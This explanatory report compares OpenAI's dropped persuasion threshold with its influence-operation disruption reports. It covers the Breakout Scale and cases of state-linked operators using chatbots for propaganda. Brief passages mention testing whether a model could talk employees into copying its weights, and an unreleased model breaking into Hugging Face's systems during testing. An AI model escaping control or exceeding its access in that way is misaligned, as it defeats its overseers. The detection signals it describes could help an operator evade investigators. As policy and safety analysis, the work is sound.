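# Influence-operation disruption reports as a substitute for persuasion capability thresholds

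## Thresholds, disruption reports and the scale for rating reach

A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. States and the contractors they hire ran such operations through fake accounts and invented news sites well before chatbots existed, and some now use language models to write, translate and plan. The companies that build the models have two tools for dealing with this. A persuasion capability threshold is a level of measured persuasive ability at which a developer commits to add safeguards or withhold a model. A disruption report is a company's public account of an operation it found using its services, including what the operation did and which accounts the company banned.

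A capability threshold applies before a company releases a model, while a disruption report comes after someone has misused it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used both until April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tests for (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It named its investigations of influence operations as one of the ways it would handle the risk instead. Whether that swap makes sense depends largely on what thresholds and reports can each measure.

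### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer covers persuasion, but it shows how capability thresholds work. Staff first test what a model can do in a dangerous area, such as biology or hacking, using evaluations designed to bring out its full capabilities. They then compare the results with a level the company set in advance. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it could give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI can deploy a High model only after safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

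This is pre-release gating, meaning that the release depends on test results or safeguards. It has force because the company commits itself before it knows the results. OpenAI still exercises a good deal of judgement, since it writes the levels, runs the tests and decides how much protection is enough. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

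For persuasion, the level has to describe an effect on people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, rated a model Critical if its content could get almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests, according to the text quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A developer can test how close a model comes by asking people what they think, letting them read the model's arguments or talk to it, and asking them again. The developer then compares the shift with that of people who got human-written arguments or none at all. This estimates persuasive effect, the change in belief or behaviour that content causes. The developer doesn't need to know who might misuse the model, or whether anyone will.

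### How a disruption investigation works

After-the-fact enforcement means finding misuse once a model is in use and banning the accounts behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the work as "detect, investigate, disrupt and expose". Investigators notice suspicious activity, work out who is behind it and what else those people are doing, ban the accounts, share what they know with other companies, and then publish their findings.

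Disruption reports began with social media platforms. By October 2018, Twitter had a public archive of posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation in St Petersburg. Facebook (now Meta) was announcing takedowns in several countries by 2019 and later published reports. OpenAI began reporting in February 2024 and says it was the first AI lab to do so.

A platform sees the finished post and the account that posted it, while an AI company sees the request behind the post, the rejected drafts and sometimes internal paperwork, such as status reports that operators ask the model to polish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of accounts that wrote both short English insults aimed at Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, and long anti-American articles in Spanish, which news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published. The insults looked like the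 work of Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Beijing network. Someone who saw only the insults on X would have had little reason to connect them with the articles.

The signals that lead investigators to such a group are mostly mundane, and each is weak alone. The accounts in the Cai Xia case prompted in Chinese and were busiest during business hours in mainland China. The language of a prompt can also contradict a cover story. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. Their operators typed in the Simplified characters of the mainland, where someone from Hong Kong would normally use Traditional ones. Use of a VPN, which hides a user's location, is another signal. Many innocent people use VPNs, but OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia or China, so an operator there needs one.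 The timing of requests can show whether a person or a program is sending them. Investigators also look for clusters of accounts that share several of these traits, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) emphasises such patterns of behaviour over any single exchange with the model.

Investigators get their firmest evidence by matching text that the model generated for a suspect account to text on the open web. In a case that OpenAI named "No Bell", a user who was probably in Russia generated articles about African politics. One of them appeared on a Ghanaian news site with garbled sentences, because someone had deleted the em dashes to hide a familiar mark of AI writing. Such a match links a private account to public activity, which evidence about working hours and VPN use cannot do.

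OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook Pages involved. OpenAI also shared its findings with other companies after banning ChatGPT accounts that were translating messages for a romance scam, and Meta traced the activity to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. Part of an investigation's effect may therefore occur on other companies' services.

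### How to read a case

Most of OpenAI's cases have the same four headings: actor, behaviour, completions (what a model writes in response to a prompt) and impact. "Trolling Stone", a case from the February 2026 report, is a typical example.

The actor section covers who was behind the accounts and how sure OpenAI is. In this case, the users very likely worked from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with others probably in Argentina and Kazakhstan, and the Pakistani part was linked to a for-hire business. Their common subject was Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The behaviour section describes how the network used the text. It ran Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, filled them with general news and pro-Rudnev articles, and had other accounts comment on those articles to simulate interest from ordinary readers. The completions were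 mainly praise for Rudnev, attacks on the Argentine legal system, and complaints about the local edition of Rolling Stone, which had written about him. One user also wanted help carrying out instructions that required every fake account to post 20 times a day.

The impact section has the least evidence behind it. The Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and the posts drew single-digit engagement. Yet some of the articles appeared in regional Argentine news outlets, and OpenAI could not establish how they got there. OpenAI's August 2026 report on a Russian campaign replaced the two middle headings with "AI activity" and "non-AI activity". This is an improvement because readers can see how much of an operation did not involve the model.

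Outsiders can check only some of this. They can read the posts and articles that are still public, but OpenAI keeps the prompts and most of the basis for judgments such as "likely" and "very likely". OpenAI itself sometimes relies on what the perpetrators wrote. In two scam cases in the same report, it warned that its main evidence of impact was the scammers' own account of their takings, which it could not verify.

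### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates impact on a scale that Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, devised before the present generation of chatbots. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, starts from the problem that outsiders can hardly ever tell whether an operation worked, because they don't know its aim. In May 2016, for example, the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies over an Islamic centre in Houston, Texas, and encouraged people on one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, against about 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first considered this a success, but later could not say whether it was one. Effects on opinion are just as hard to observe. Measuring them properly means polling the target audience before, during and after a campaign, and investigators usually discover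 campaigns halfway through. People's views on subjects such as an election or a war also change for many other reasons.

Raw audience figures do not solve the problem. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the Agency's posts. Nimmo objected that the number left out every other platform, did not allow for fake accounts boosting the posts, and did not show how often each person saw them.

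He proposed tracking how content moves instead. Every operation has an insertion point, where the operator first plants the content, and may have breakout moments, when the content spreads on its own into a new community. The further the content travels, the higher the operation's category.

| Category | What qualifies | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, and no spread beyond the community at the insertion point | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within a couple of hours |
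| Two | Spread to new communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread | Spamouflage in 2019, active on three platforms, with reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several platforms, with spread on more than one | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the mainstream press covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
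| Five | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person repeats it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Kremlin outlet Sputnik had promoted |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, after which its chair resigned |

Suppose an operator wants to embarrass a government and invents a story that its new electric buses catch fire. Ten fake accounts post it in a Facebook group for commuters, where it gets some angry replies and goes no further. This is Category One. If a commuter shares it with a parents' group, also on Facebook, it reaches Category Two. If someone then takes a screenshot and strangers pass it around on X and TikTok, it reaches Category Three. It rises to Category Four when a national newspaper runs an article on the rumour, Category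 Five when a candidate for mayor brings it up in a debate, and Category Six when the transport ministry takes the buses off the road.

A category describes an operation at one moment, so an operation's rating can fall as well as rise. Nimmo regarded Category Three as unstable because a story that spreads across several platforms tends to attract reporters. The tone of their coverage doesn't affect the rating. If the newspaper had written about the buses only to debunk the story, the operation would still be rated Four, because the debunking would have exposed new people to the story.

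Applying the scale takes some interpretation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a simple case, a Category One operation active on a single platform with no sign of breakout. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a Category Two operation that was active on several platforms but often drew replies only from its own accounts. Planted articles are harder to classify. OpenAI put both Trolling Stone and No Bell at the low end of Category Four because news sites had published their articles. But breakout in Nimmo's scale means organic spread, and an outlet that prints a submitted article under a false byline looks rather like another insertion point. In the Latin American case, one of the articles carried a "sponsored" label, and the operator had asked ChatGPT to translate what looked like receipts from a news organisation.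 A Category Four rating based on paid placement is weak evidence that anyone found the material worth repeating.

However, Johnson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks are rated above Two. The article covered a Russian operation that OpenAI had just rated Five.

### Reach and persuasive effect

The scale measures reach, or how many people, communities or media outlets an operation's content got to, and at the upper levels it also takes in the public reaction. It does not measure persuasive effect, as Nimmo stated explicitly. He thought it impractical to measure changes in sentiment while an operation is running, and offered the scale as a guide to potential impact because content has to reach people before it can change their minds. The commuters in the bus story, for example, may already have hated the buses.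 The Houston rallies count as a Six because of the call to bring weapons, regardless of turnout.

The omission matters more for some operations than for others. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns designed to go viral but misses those that work by building relationships. Its example is an operation that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exposed in April 2025, in which a commercial service ran fake personas for political clients. Anthropic called at the time for additional ways to evaluate such operations. A persona that spends months befriending 200 people in one online community, and changes the votes of half of them, would rate a One on the scale.

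A rating applies to the whole operation, so it also does not isolate uplift, which is what a model let the operation do beyond what it could have done without that model. OpenAI gave the Russian campaign of August 2026 a low Three, partly because of Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, although the operators had used ChatGPT mostly for promotional posts. In the Nine–emdash Line case, OpenAI judged from the prompts that using the model for research had made the operators' work more convenient without necessarily making them more capable. That judgement about uplift did not affect the Category Two rating, which would have been the same if the model had made them more capable.

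*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether these campaigns change opinion at all, even though AI can increase both their quantity and their quality. A persuasion test before release addresses part of that question directly, though under artificial conditions. A Breakout rating cannot address it and can even mislead. A far more persuasive model would not raise the ratings if its users posted from accounts that nobody follows, and a clumsy rumour could reach Category Five because one politician repeated it.

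## OpenAI's persuasion threshold and its removal in April 2025

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI undertook to measure four dangers: persuasion, hacking, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called the document a beta and its risk levels speculative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently predicted on Twitter that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, as The Decoder reported at the time.

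### The four levels

OpenAI defined persuasive capability partly by the cost of producing persuasive content. Strong persuasion is rare because it usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation on a doorstep or a polished podcast. A model that can match a given standard of human persuasion can produce content up to that standard for nearly nothing. The levels therefore compare a model's output, whether an article or a conversation, with that of increasingly strong human persuaders.

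| Level | How well the model persuades | Why OpenAI drew the line there | What OpenAI could do with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are very common and have little impact | Develop and release it |
| Medium | About as well as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable outlet or a conversation with a random person | It would be like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams | Develop and release it |
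| High | About as well as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Well enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Neither |

The last column depends on the score after safeguards. OpenAI planned to score each model with and without its safeguards, so a model that scored High without them could still be released if they brought it down to Medium. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse certain requests or offering it only to trusted users.

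In one of the framework's two worked examples, a newly trained model scores High for persuasion, and the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. OpenAI has to hold the model back until safeguards bring the score down to Medium. It also has to tighten security, because foreign disinformation groups would have a reason to steal the model. OpenAI releases the model only after staff have continued testing it and an outside auditor has confirmed the lower score. The security step covers a case that account bans cannot, since a group could run a stolen copy on its own computers.

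The boundary between Medium and High mattered most, but it was vague. OpenAI did not explain who would count as a country-wide change agent, and its reason for that level largely repeated the phrase. Researchers can commission op-eds to compare with a model's writing, but it is much harder to see what they would use as a comparison for someone who changes the mind of a whole country.

### How OpenAI tested for persuasion

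The 2023 framework included a mock scorecard to show what evidence might count. The figures were placeholders, but the tests were specific. Some measured whether the model's articles changed political beliefs more than human-written ones did, or whether a digital "friend" did so over a long series of conversations. Others measured whether people took actions such as donating to charity, installing a browser extension or entering a password on a phishing site. OpenAI also proposed testing whether a model could persuade OpenAI employees to run sabotaged code or copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new location.

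The last item on the list was monitored misuse, which covered the share of users using the model for political persuasion and whether OpenAI had found any electoral campaigns relying on it. In its original plan, OpenAI therefore treated investigators' findings as one input into the persuasion score, and not yet as a separate way of handling the risk.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a text and speech model, describes two persuasion experiments. In the text experiment, GPT-4o wrote articles and chatted with participants about political topics, including abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. OpenAI compared the resulting changes in opinion with those produced by professional writers' articles. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. This result put the text model just inside Medium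 under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance.

Three wins out of twelve is weak evidence that the model was superior, since a few comparisons can go either way by chance. But the Medium threshold only required the model to be roughly comparable to something like a newspaper op-ed, so it did not need to win any comparisons.

The voice experiment was larger. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race, presumably to avoid influencing a close election. Participants listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and the persuader was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured how much their hypothetical party preferences shifted, and asked again a week later.

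| Persuader | Effect immediately | Effect one week later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human, conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o, audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human, audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's conversations had about 65% of the effect on opinions that human conversations had, and its audio clips had about 78% of the effect of human clips. OpenAI rated the voice model Low for persuasion. Most of the effect faded within a week for both GPT-4o and the human persuaders. Participants heard the opposing side in a debriefing, but this came after the second survey, so it does not explain the fading.

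These experiments measured persuasive effect, which a Breakout rating does not measure, though only for brief exposures. The digital friend test from the mock scorecard would have more closely matched operations that build relationships over months, but OpenAI reported no such test for GPT-4o.

Persuasion was GPT-4o's only Medium score. OpenAI used the highest category score as the model's overall rating, so persuasion alone raised that rating to Medium, one level below the rating that would have required OpenAI to withhold the model. The company later published Preparedness results for o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, among others. By April 2025, its recent models had reached Medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

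### Whether a score ever held back a release

A Medium score did not restrict anything. If OpenAI followed its own rules, no model it released scored High after safeguards, so none of them triggered the formal limit on persuasion.

The nearest thing to an exception came in February 2025, when OpenAI reportedly kept the model behind deep research out of its API while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. People could still use deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in ChatGPT. The API lets outside developers build a model into their own software, which would also make it easier to generate persuasive text automatically and in bulk.

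The framework did not require the delay. OpenAI could release a model rated Medium by any route, and it had already offered GPT-4o through the API with that rating. The voluntary delay limited one route to the model rather than its release. Still, it suggests that assessing persuasion before each release could make OpenAI more cautious even when its framework did not require caution. Without that assessment, a company has fewer occasions to reconsider how it releases a model.

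When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped the terms "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its Preparedness work. It also removed the persuasion threshold, which its models had approached but never reached. The removal therefore did not release any model that the old rules had been blocking, and any harm from it would come from later, more persuasive models.

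### What OpenAI put in its place

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion risks outside the framework, partly through the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. It would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and continue to investigate misuse, "including detecting and disrupting influence operations".

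In the framework's slightly longer explanation, OpenAI wrote that it prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards to support this. It said it would keep studying the persuasive and relational capabilities of its models. It also argued that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions, and cited its work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state legislation on the subject in Florida and California.

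Most of the work of stopping covert operations falls to the investigators, because the other measures are less effective against them. A ban on campaigning may deter a political consultant who wants to keep an account in good standing, but someone who runs fake news sites for a government will ignore it. A model trained to follow the Model Spec may refuse an openly manipulative request, but the user in the No Bell case wanted articles about African politics, and a real journalist might ask for much the same thing. Provenance records are of little use once an operator has pasted a paragraph of text into a Facebook comment.

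OpenAI published its first report devoted to influence operations in May 2024, so for about a year it had both the reports and the threshold. When it removed the threshold in April 2025, it listed its investigations of these operations among several ways of dealing with a risk that it no longer considered suitable for the framework. It did not claim that the investigations were equivalent to a threshold, and the decision did not expand them or set them any new targets.

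OpenAI holds monitoring to a stricter standard in the categories it kept. If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI may rely partly on monitoring to make it safe to release, but it must first make the case that its monitors can catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Staff must choose a way to measure how well the safeguard works and set a standard for it, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the protection is sufficient. The framework does not commit OpenAI to finding a given share of influence operations, or to finding them within a given time. When OpenAI removed the persuasion threshold, it therefore removed the advance test of its monitoring as well as the test of the model.

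Outsiders also lost information, because OpenAI commits, for major releases, to publishing capability evaluation results in each tracked category, and persuasion is no longer a tracked category. Continued research on persuasion could fill the gap, but OpenAI does not say in the framework when it will do this research or whether it will publish the results.

### The criteria and the arguments over them

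OpenAI gave its reason for the exclusion in a single sentence. The framework focuses on risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". There are five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
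- Severe: thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, or for that cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI did not specify which of these criteria persuasion fails, but the reference to severe harm suggests the third. A definition of severe harm based on deaths and dollars will tend to leave out a manipulated election, because it need not kill anyone and there is no agreed way to price the damage.

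The definition of catastrophic risk cannot fully explain the removal, because it hardly changed. In 2023 OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many individuals, and the framework included persuasion then. OpenAI's reasoning about which capabilities to track did change. The 2023 categories were meant to be the smallest set of tripwires for any catastrophe that OpenAI could reasonably envision. By that standard, a persuasive model deserves attention even if persuasion itself kills nobody, since the model might, for example, talk an employee into helping it escape. Part of this concern survives in the framework's second version under Long-range Autonomy, which covers models that can carry out long plans without human direction, including by tricking people where necessary.

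The case that persuasion is measurable is mixed. OpenAI had measured it with thousands of participants, which is more than many risks allow, but a six-point shift in a hypothetical party preference is weak evidence about whether a real influence operation could change an election's outcome. An experiment that needs 3,800 people and a week's wait is also a poor fit for the second version, which relies heavily on automated evaluations so that testing can keep pace with more frequent releases. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for dropping persuasion, although it may have contributed.

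Persuasion could meet the fourth criterion even though propaganda is old, because OpenAI's wording allows for outcomes that are new only in their scale or cost. The 2023 levels were about a model making persuasion nearly free. An operation that holds a million tailored conversations at once would seem to qualify if the conversations persuaded people.

The GPT-4o results support OpenAI on the final criterion. The effects mostly faded without intervention, which suggests the harm is not irremediable. This argument could still fail because of timing. If an operation shifts votes two days before an election, the result stands even if the voters change their minds back by the following week.

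The blogger thezvi took the decision to mean that OpenAI regards persuasion as a mundane and reversible harm, and he strongly disagreed. He accepted that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but he did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He cited the old Critical level as evidence. A model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest would be a different kind of danger from cheaper propaganda. After-the-fact enforcement would handle it badly, because the harm could be done before an investigator noticed the account.

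Nothing OpenAI had measured came close to that level. GPT-4o was less persuasive than a human in conversation, and by April 2025 later models had only reached Medium. But in the same document that dropped persuasion, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It kept those thresholds because it expected more capable models soon. That reasoning also applies to persuasion, unless OpenAI has grounds for thinking that persuasive ability will level off, and it gave none.

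OpenAI could also have compromised by making persuasion a research category. The second version introduced these categories for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there. Doing the same with persuasion would not have restricted any release by itself, but it would have committed the company to developing threat models and better tests, having the Safety Advisory Group review the results periodically, and publishing summaries where feasible. thezvi objected in particular to leaving persuasion out of the research categories. This is the hardest part of the decision to defend, because those categories were the obvious place for persuasion if the problem was that the science was immature.

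A persuasion threshold under the new rules might have offered less protection than the old one appeared to. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released something similar. The framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the competitor lacks comparable safeguards, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Persuasion would have been a natural candidate for this exception, since operators can also get fluent political text from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

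### Later versions, up to December 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI again listed persuasion as a serious risk, but in its *Frontier Governance Framework* rather than the Preparedness Framework. The newer document explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers four kinds of systemic risk, one of which is harmful manipulation, defined to include influence operations and election interference.

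OpenAI set out three tiers of capability, each with a description and examples, for hacking, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. The passage on manipulation referred to "this risk tier" and warned that it might change substantially, although OpenAI had defined no such tier. OpenAI also estimated the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but described its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

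The same document favours enforcement over testing more strongly than the April 2025 text did. OpenAI wrote that many manipulation risks, including influence operations, are best addressed through measures such as post-deployment monitoring "rather than model evaluations before deployment". The April text had listed monitoring only as one way of handling the risk. The newer document still does not call the reports equivalent to a threshold.

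A reasonable argument supports that position, although OpenAI did not spell it out. The damage an influence operation does depends on who sees the content, when, and whether they trust the account that posted it, and a test of the model alone cannot measure any of this. But the damage from a cyberattack also depends on the attacker and the target, and OpenAI still tests hacking ability before release and monitors for misuse afterwards.

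In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that it might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* described the stronger safeguards that this required. No persuasion test result could have set off the same process, because the framework no longer had a threshold for persuasion.

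OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The immediate causes were Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face breach, neither of which gives OpenAI much reason to revisit persuasion. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra in September, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December 2026.

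## The reports of 2024 and 2025 from OpenAI and Anthropic

By the time OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold in April 2025, it had published three main reports on influence operations, and nearly all of the operations in them had failed to find an audience. It published two more later that year, with similar results. This record supported the view that investigators could handle the risk without a threshold. In most of the cases, people used a chatbot to write things, and the main exception was a case that Anthropic reported.

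### Five operations and very few readers

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, published in May 2024, covered five operations that the company had disrupted in the previous three months. Only one of them, Bad Grammar, was new to researchers.

| Operation | Origin | What it used the models for | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Debugging code for posting on Telegram; short political comments in Russian and English | Very few comments got a like or a reply | One |
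| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and correcting articles; turning articles into Facebook posts | On the meme site 9GAG, 5 to 10 upvotes per post, mostly from its own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes | Two |
| Spamouflage | China | Comments and articles; debugging code; summarising posts by critics of Beijing | Some posts apparently had no viewers except OpenAI's investigators | Two |
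| International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) | Iran | Writing and proofreading articles; headlines and website tags | 10, 76 and 274 followers on its three social media accounts | Two |
| Zero Zeno | STOIC, an Israeli campaign firm | Articles, comments and invented personas | Little engagement beyond its own accounts; the only video on one YouTube channel had no views | Two |

Bad Grammar scored a One because it stayed on Telegram, while IUVM scored a Two because its following, though tiny, was spread over several platforms. Bad Grammar's lower rating therefore doesn't mean that it had the fewest readers.

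The model usually handled one part of a longer process. Bad Grammar's operators first had it debug what was apparently code for posting on Telegram automatically. They then picked a post, often from one of three favourite channels, and had the model write a reply. It wrote the English replies as invented Americans from both sides of politics. At least a dozen Telegram accounts posted the replies, and sometimes two personas argued opposite sides under the same post. Real users mostly ignored them, though the operators seem to have had a private conversation with someone who was apparently a cryptocurrency scammer.

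The operators made mistakes even when their text was fluent. Bad Grammar posted the model's refusals as comments. IUVM published a set of website tags that included the model's reply to the request for tags. Doppelganger captioned a video about Gaza with a comment about Ukraine, and when its accounts replied "lol" to one another on 9GAG, other users called them bots.

OpenAI summed this up as "evolution, not revolution" and urged readers to distinguish effort from effect. The operators were producing more text but were not getting more attention from real audiences. But OpenAI warned that such operations could reach higher categories later, especially if journalists, influencers or politicians unwittingly repeated their material.

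### The October 2024 update

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported more than 20 operations and deceptive networks disrupted since the start of the year. That figure included hackers as well as the five operations from May. Eight of the new case studies were not about hacking, and one of these described a network that befriended sports fans on X to send them gambling links.

The case that spread furthest was a hoax about AI. In June 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message showing that a Russian troll had run out of ChatGPT credits while arguing for Donald Trump. The message was fake, probably made by someone in the United States, and the computer code in it was invalid. The post got five reposts, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. OpenAI rated the hoax at the upper end of Category Three.

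Only one operation that used the models to influence people was also rated Three, and OpenAI later lowered the rating. "Stop News", run by what looked like a Russian marketing company, published websites that posed as British and African news outlets. Several real organisations, including a church in Yorkshire and a school in Wales, appeared to have announced partnerships with the British sites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add the announcements to the organisations' websites. OpenAI lowered the rating to Two in October 2025, a sensible correction that took a year and depended on outsiders checking the public evidence.

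OpenAI found four networks that had posted about elections in 2024 and rated all four Category Two. One network, in Rwanda, posted at least several thousand messages on X in favour of the ruling party. None of the posts OpenAI found got more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. Some of the network's hashtags entered the country's top ten trends, but the party's official account, which had over 300,000 followers, was also using one of them. OpenAI could not tell how much the AI-written posts had contributed.

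A2Z, another of the four, fits less well with the idea that AI had changed little. Its operator used OpenAI's models to run fake personas on X and Facebook, many of which praised the government of Azerbaijan. The models wrote the personas' biographies, analysed other people's posts, and drafted and proofread replies in at least eleven languages. OpenAI identified about 150 accounts and suspected there were more. It judged that, before AI, an operation of this size would probably have needed a large team of trolls, with the added costs and risk of leaks.

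The most popular persona that OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and the most successful Facebook post had 36 reactions. But real people sometimes argued with the personas, and OpenAI put the operation at the top of Category Two. When OpenAI banned the operator in early June 2024, the known accounts stopped posting and stayed silent through the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. Some started again in late August, and a few of their new posts seemed to come from another developer's model. This is probably the best evidence in the early reports that a ban can disrupt an operation. The operator had relied on one company's models for so many tasks that losing them stopped nearly all of its activity.

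### Planted articles, bulk comments and private messages

In February 2025, OpenAI gave a Chinese-origin operation it named "Sponsored Discontent" a rating of Four, the highest in its five reports. The operation was behind both the insults aimed at Cai Xia and the articles in Latin American news outlets. The operators asked ChatGPT to translate articles already public in Chinese into Spanish and expand them. News sites often published the results the same day, nearly always crediting the same person. OpenAI listed 19 published articles that matched the accounts' output, 14 of them on Peruvian sites. The articles covered subjects such as homelessness, fentanyl and a strike by hotel workers, and the activity was heaviest before the 2024 summit of Pacific economies in Peru.

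OpenAI based its rating of Four on the wide readership of the news sites. It could not find out how many people had read the articles themselves, and a popular newspaper can publish many articles that few people read. The insults, which had no paid placement, got minimal engagement.

The Philippine campaign, "High Five", relied on volume instead. OpenAI reported it in June 2025 and linked it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company there. The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about President Ferdinand Marcos and other political news, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, typically ten words or fewer, in English or Taglish, a mixture of English and Tagalog. The comments praised Marcos or attacked his vice-president, Sara Duterte. The operators also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign,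 probably to show to clients.

On TikTok, dozens of accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels the operation ran. On Facebook, the comments appeared under stories from real news outlets. The operators wanted to flood those comment sections, but they posted only several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one television network's post. Most of the comments OpenAI found had no likes, replies or shares, and the rest had only single-digit numbers. The TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and their videos got anywhere from under 100 to over a million views. OpenAI rated the campaign Two.

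OpenAI warned that the TikTok figures might be inflated, and an earlier case shows how large the inflation can be. In November 2024, OpenAI disrupted a supposed youth organisation that was campaigning in Ghana's presidential election. Its Instagram account had about 900,000 followers, but 54% of them also followed the same account about Australian legislation, which is hard to explain if they were Ghanaian voters. Many of its posts had 30 to 32 comments, and the operators regularly generated comments in sets of 30, so perhaps two comments at most on each of these posts were real. On X, where the numbers looked more natural, the organisation had 1,535 followers. OpenAI rated this operation Two as well.

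While High Five was praising Marcos, Nine–emdash Line, a Chinese-origin operation described in OpenAI's October 2025 report, was attacking him. Its posts accused him of drug use and election manipulation, and some shared a video of him supposedly taking drugs, which did not come from OpenAI's models. The operation also accused Vietnam of harming the environment in the South China Sea and insulted Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists in Cantonese. The operators used ChatGPT for planning as well. They asked how to start a TikTok challenge around an existing hashtag about immigrants' stories, and got a script with suggestions for music and pictures.

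OpenAI published no follower or view totals for Nine–emdash Line. It reported only that most of the posts and accounts got little or no engagement, and rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Some of the X accounts stayed online after OpenAI banned their operators' ChatGPT accounts, and the Philippine news site Philstar.com found them independently.

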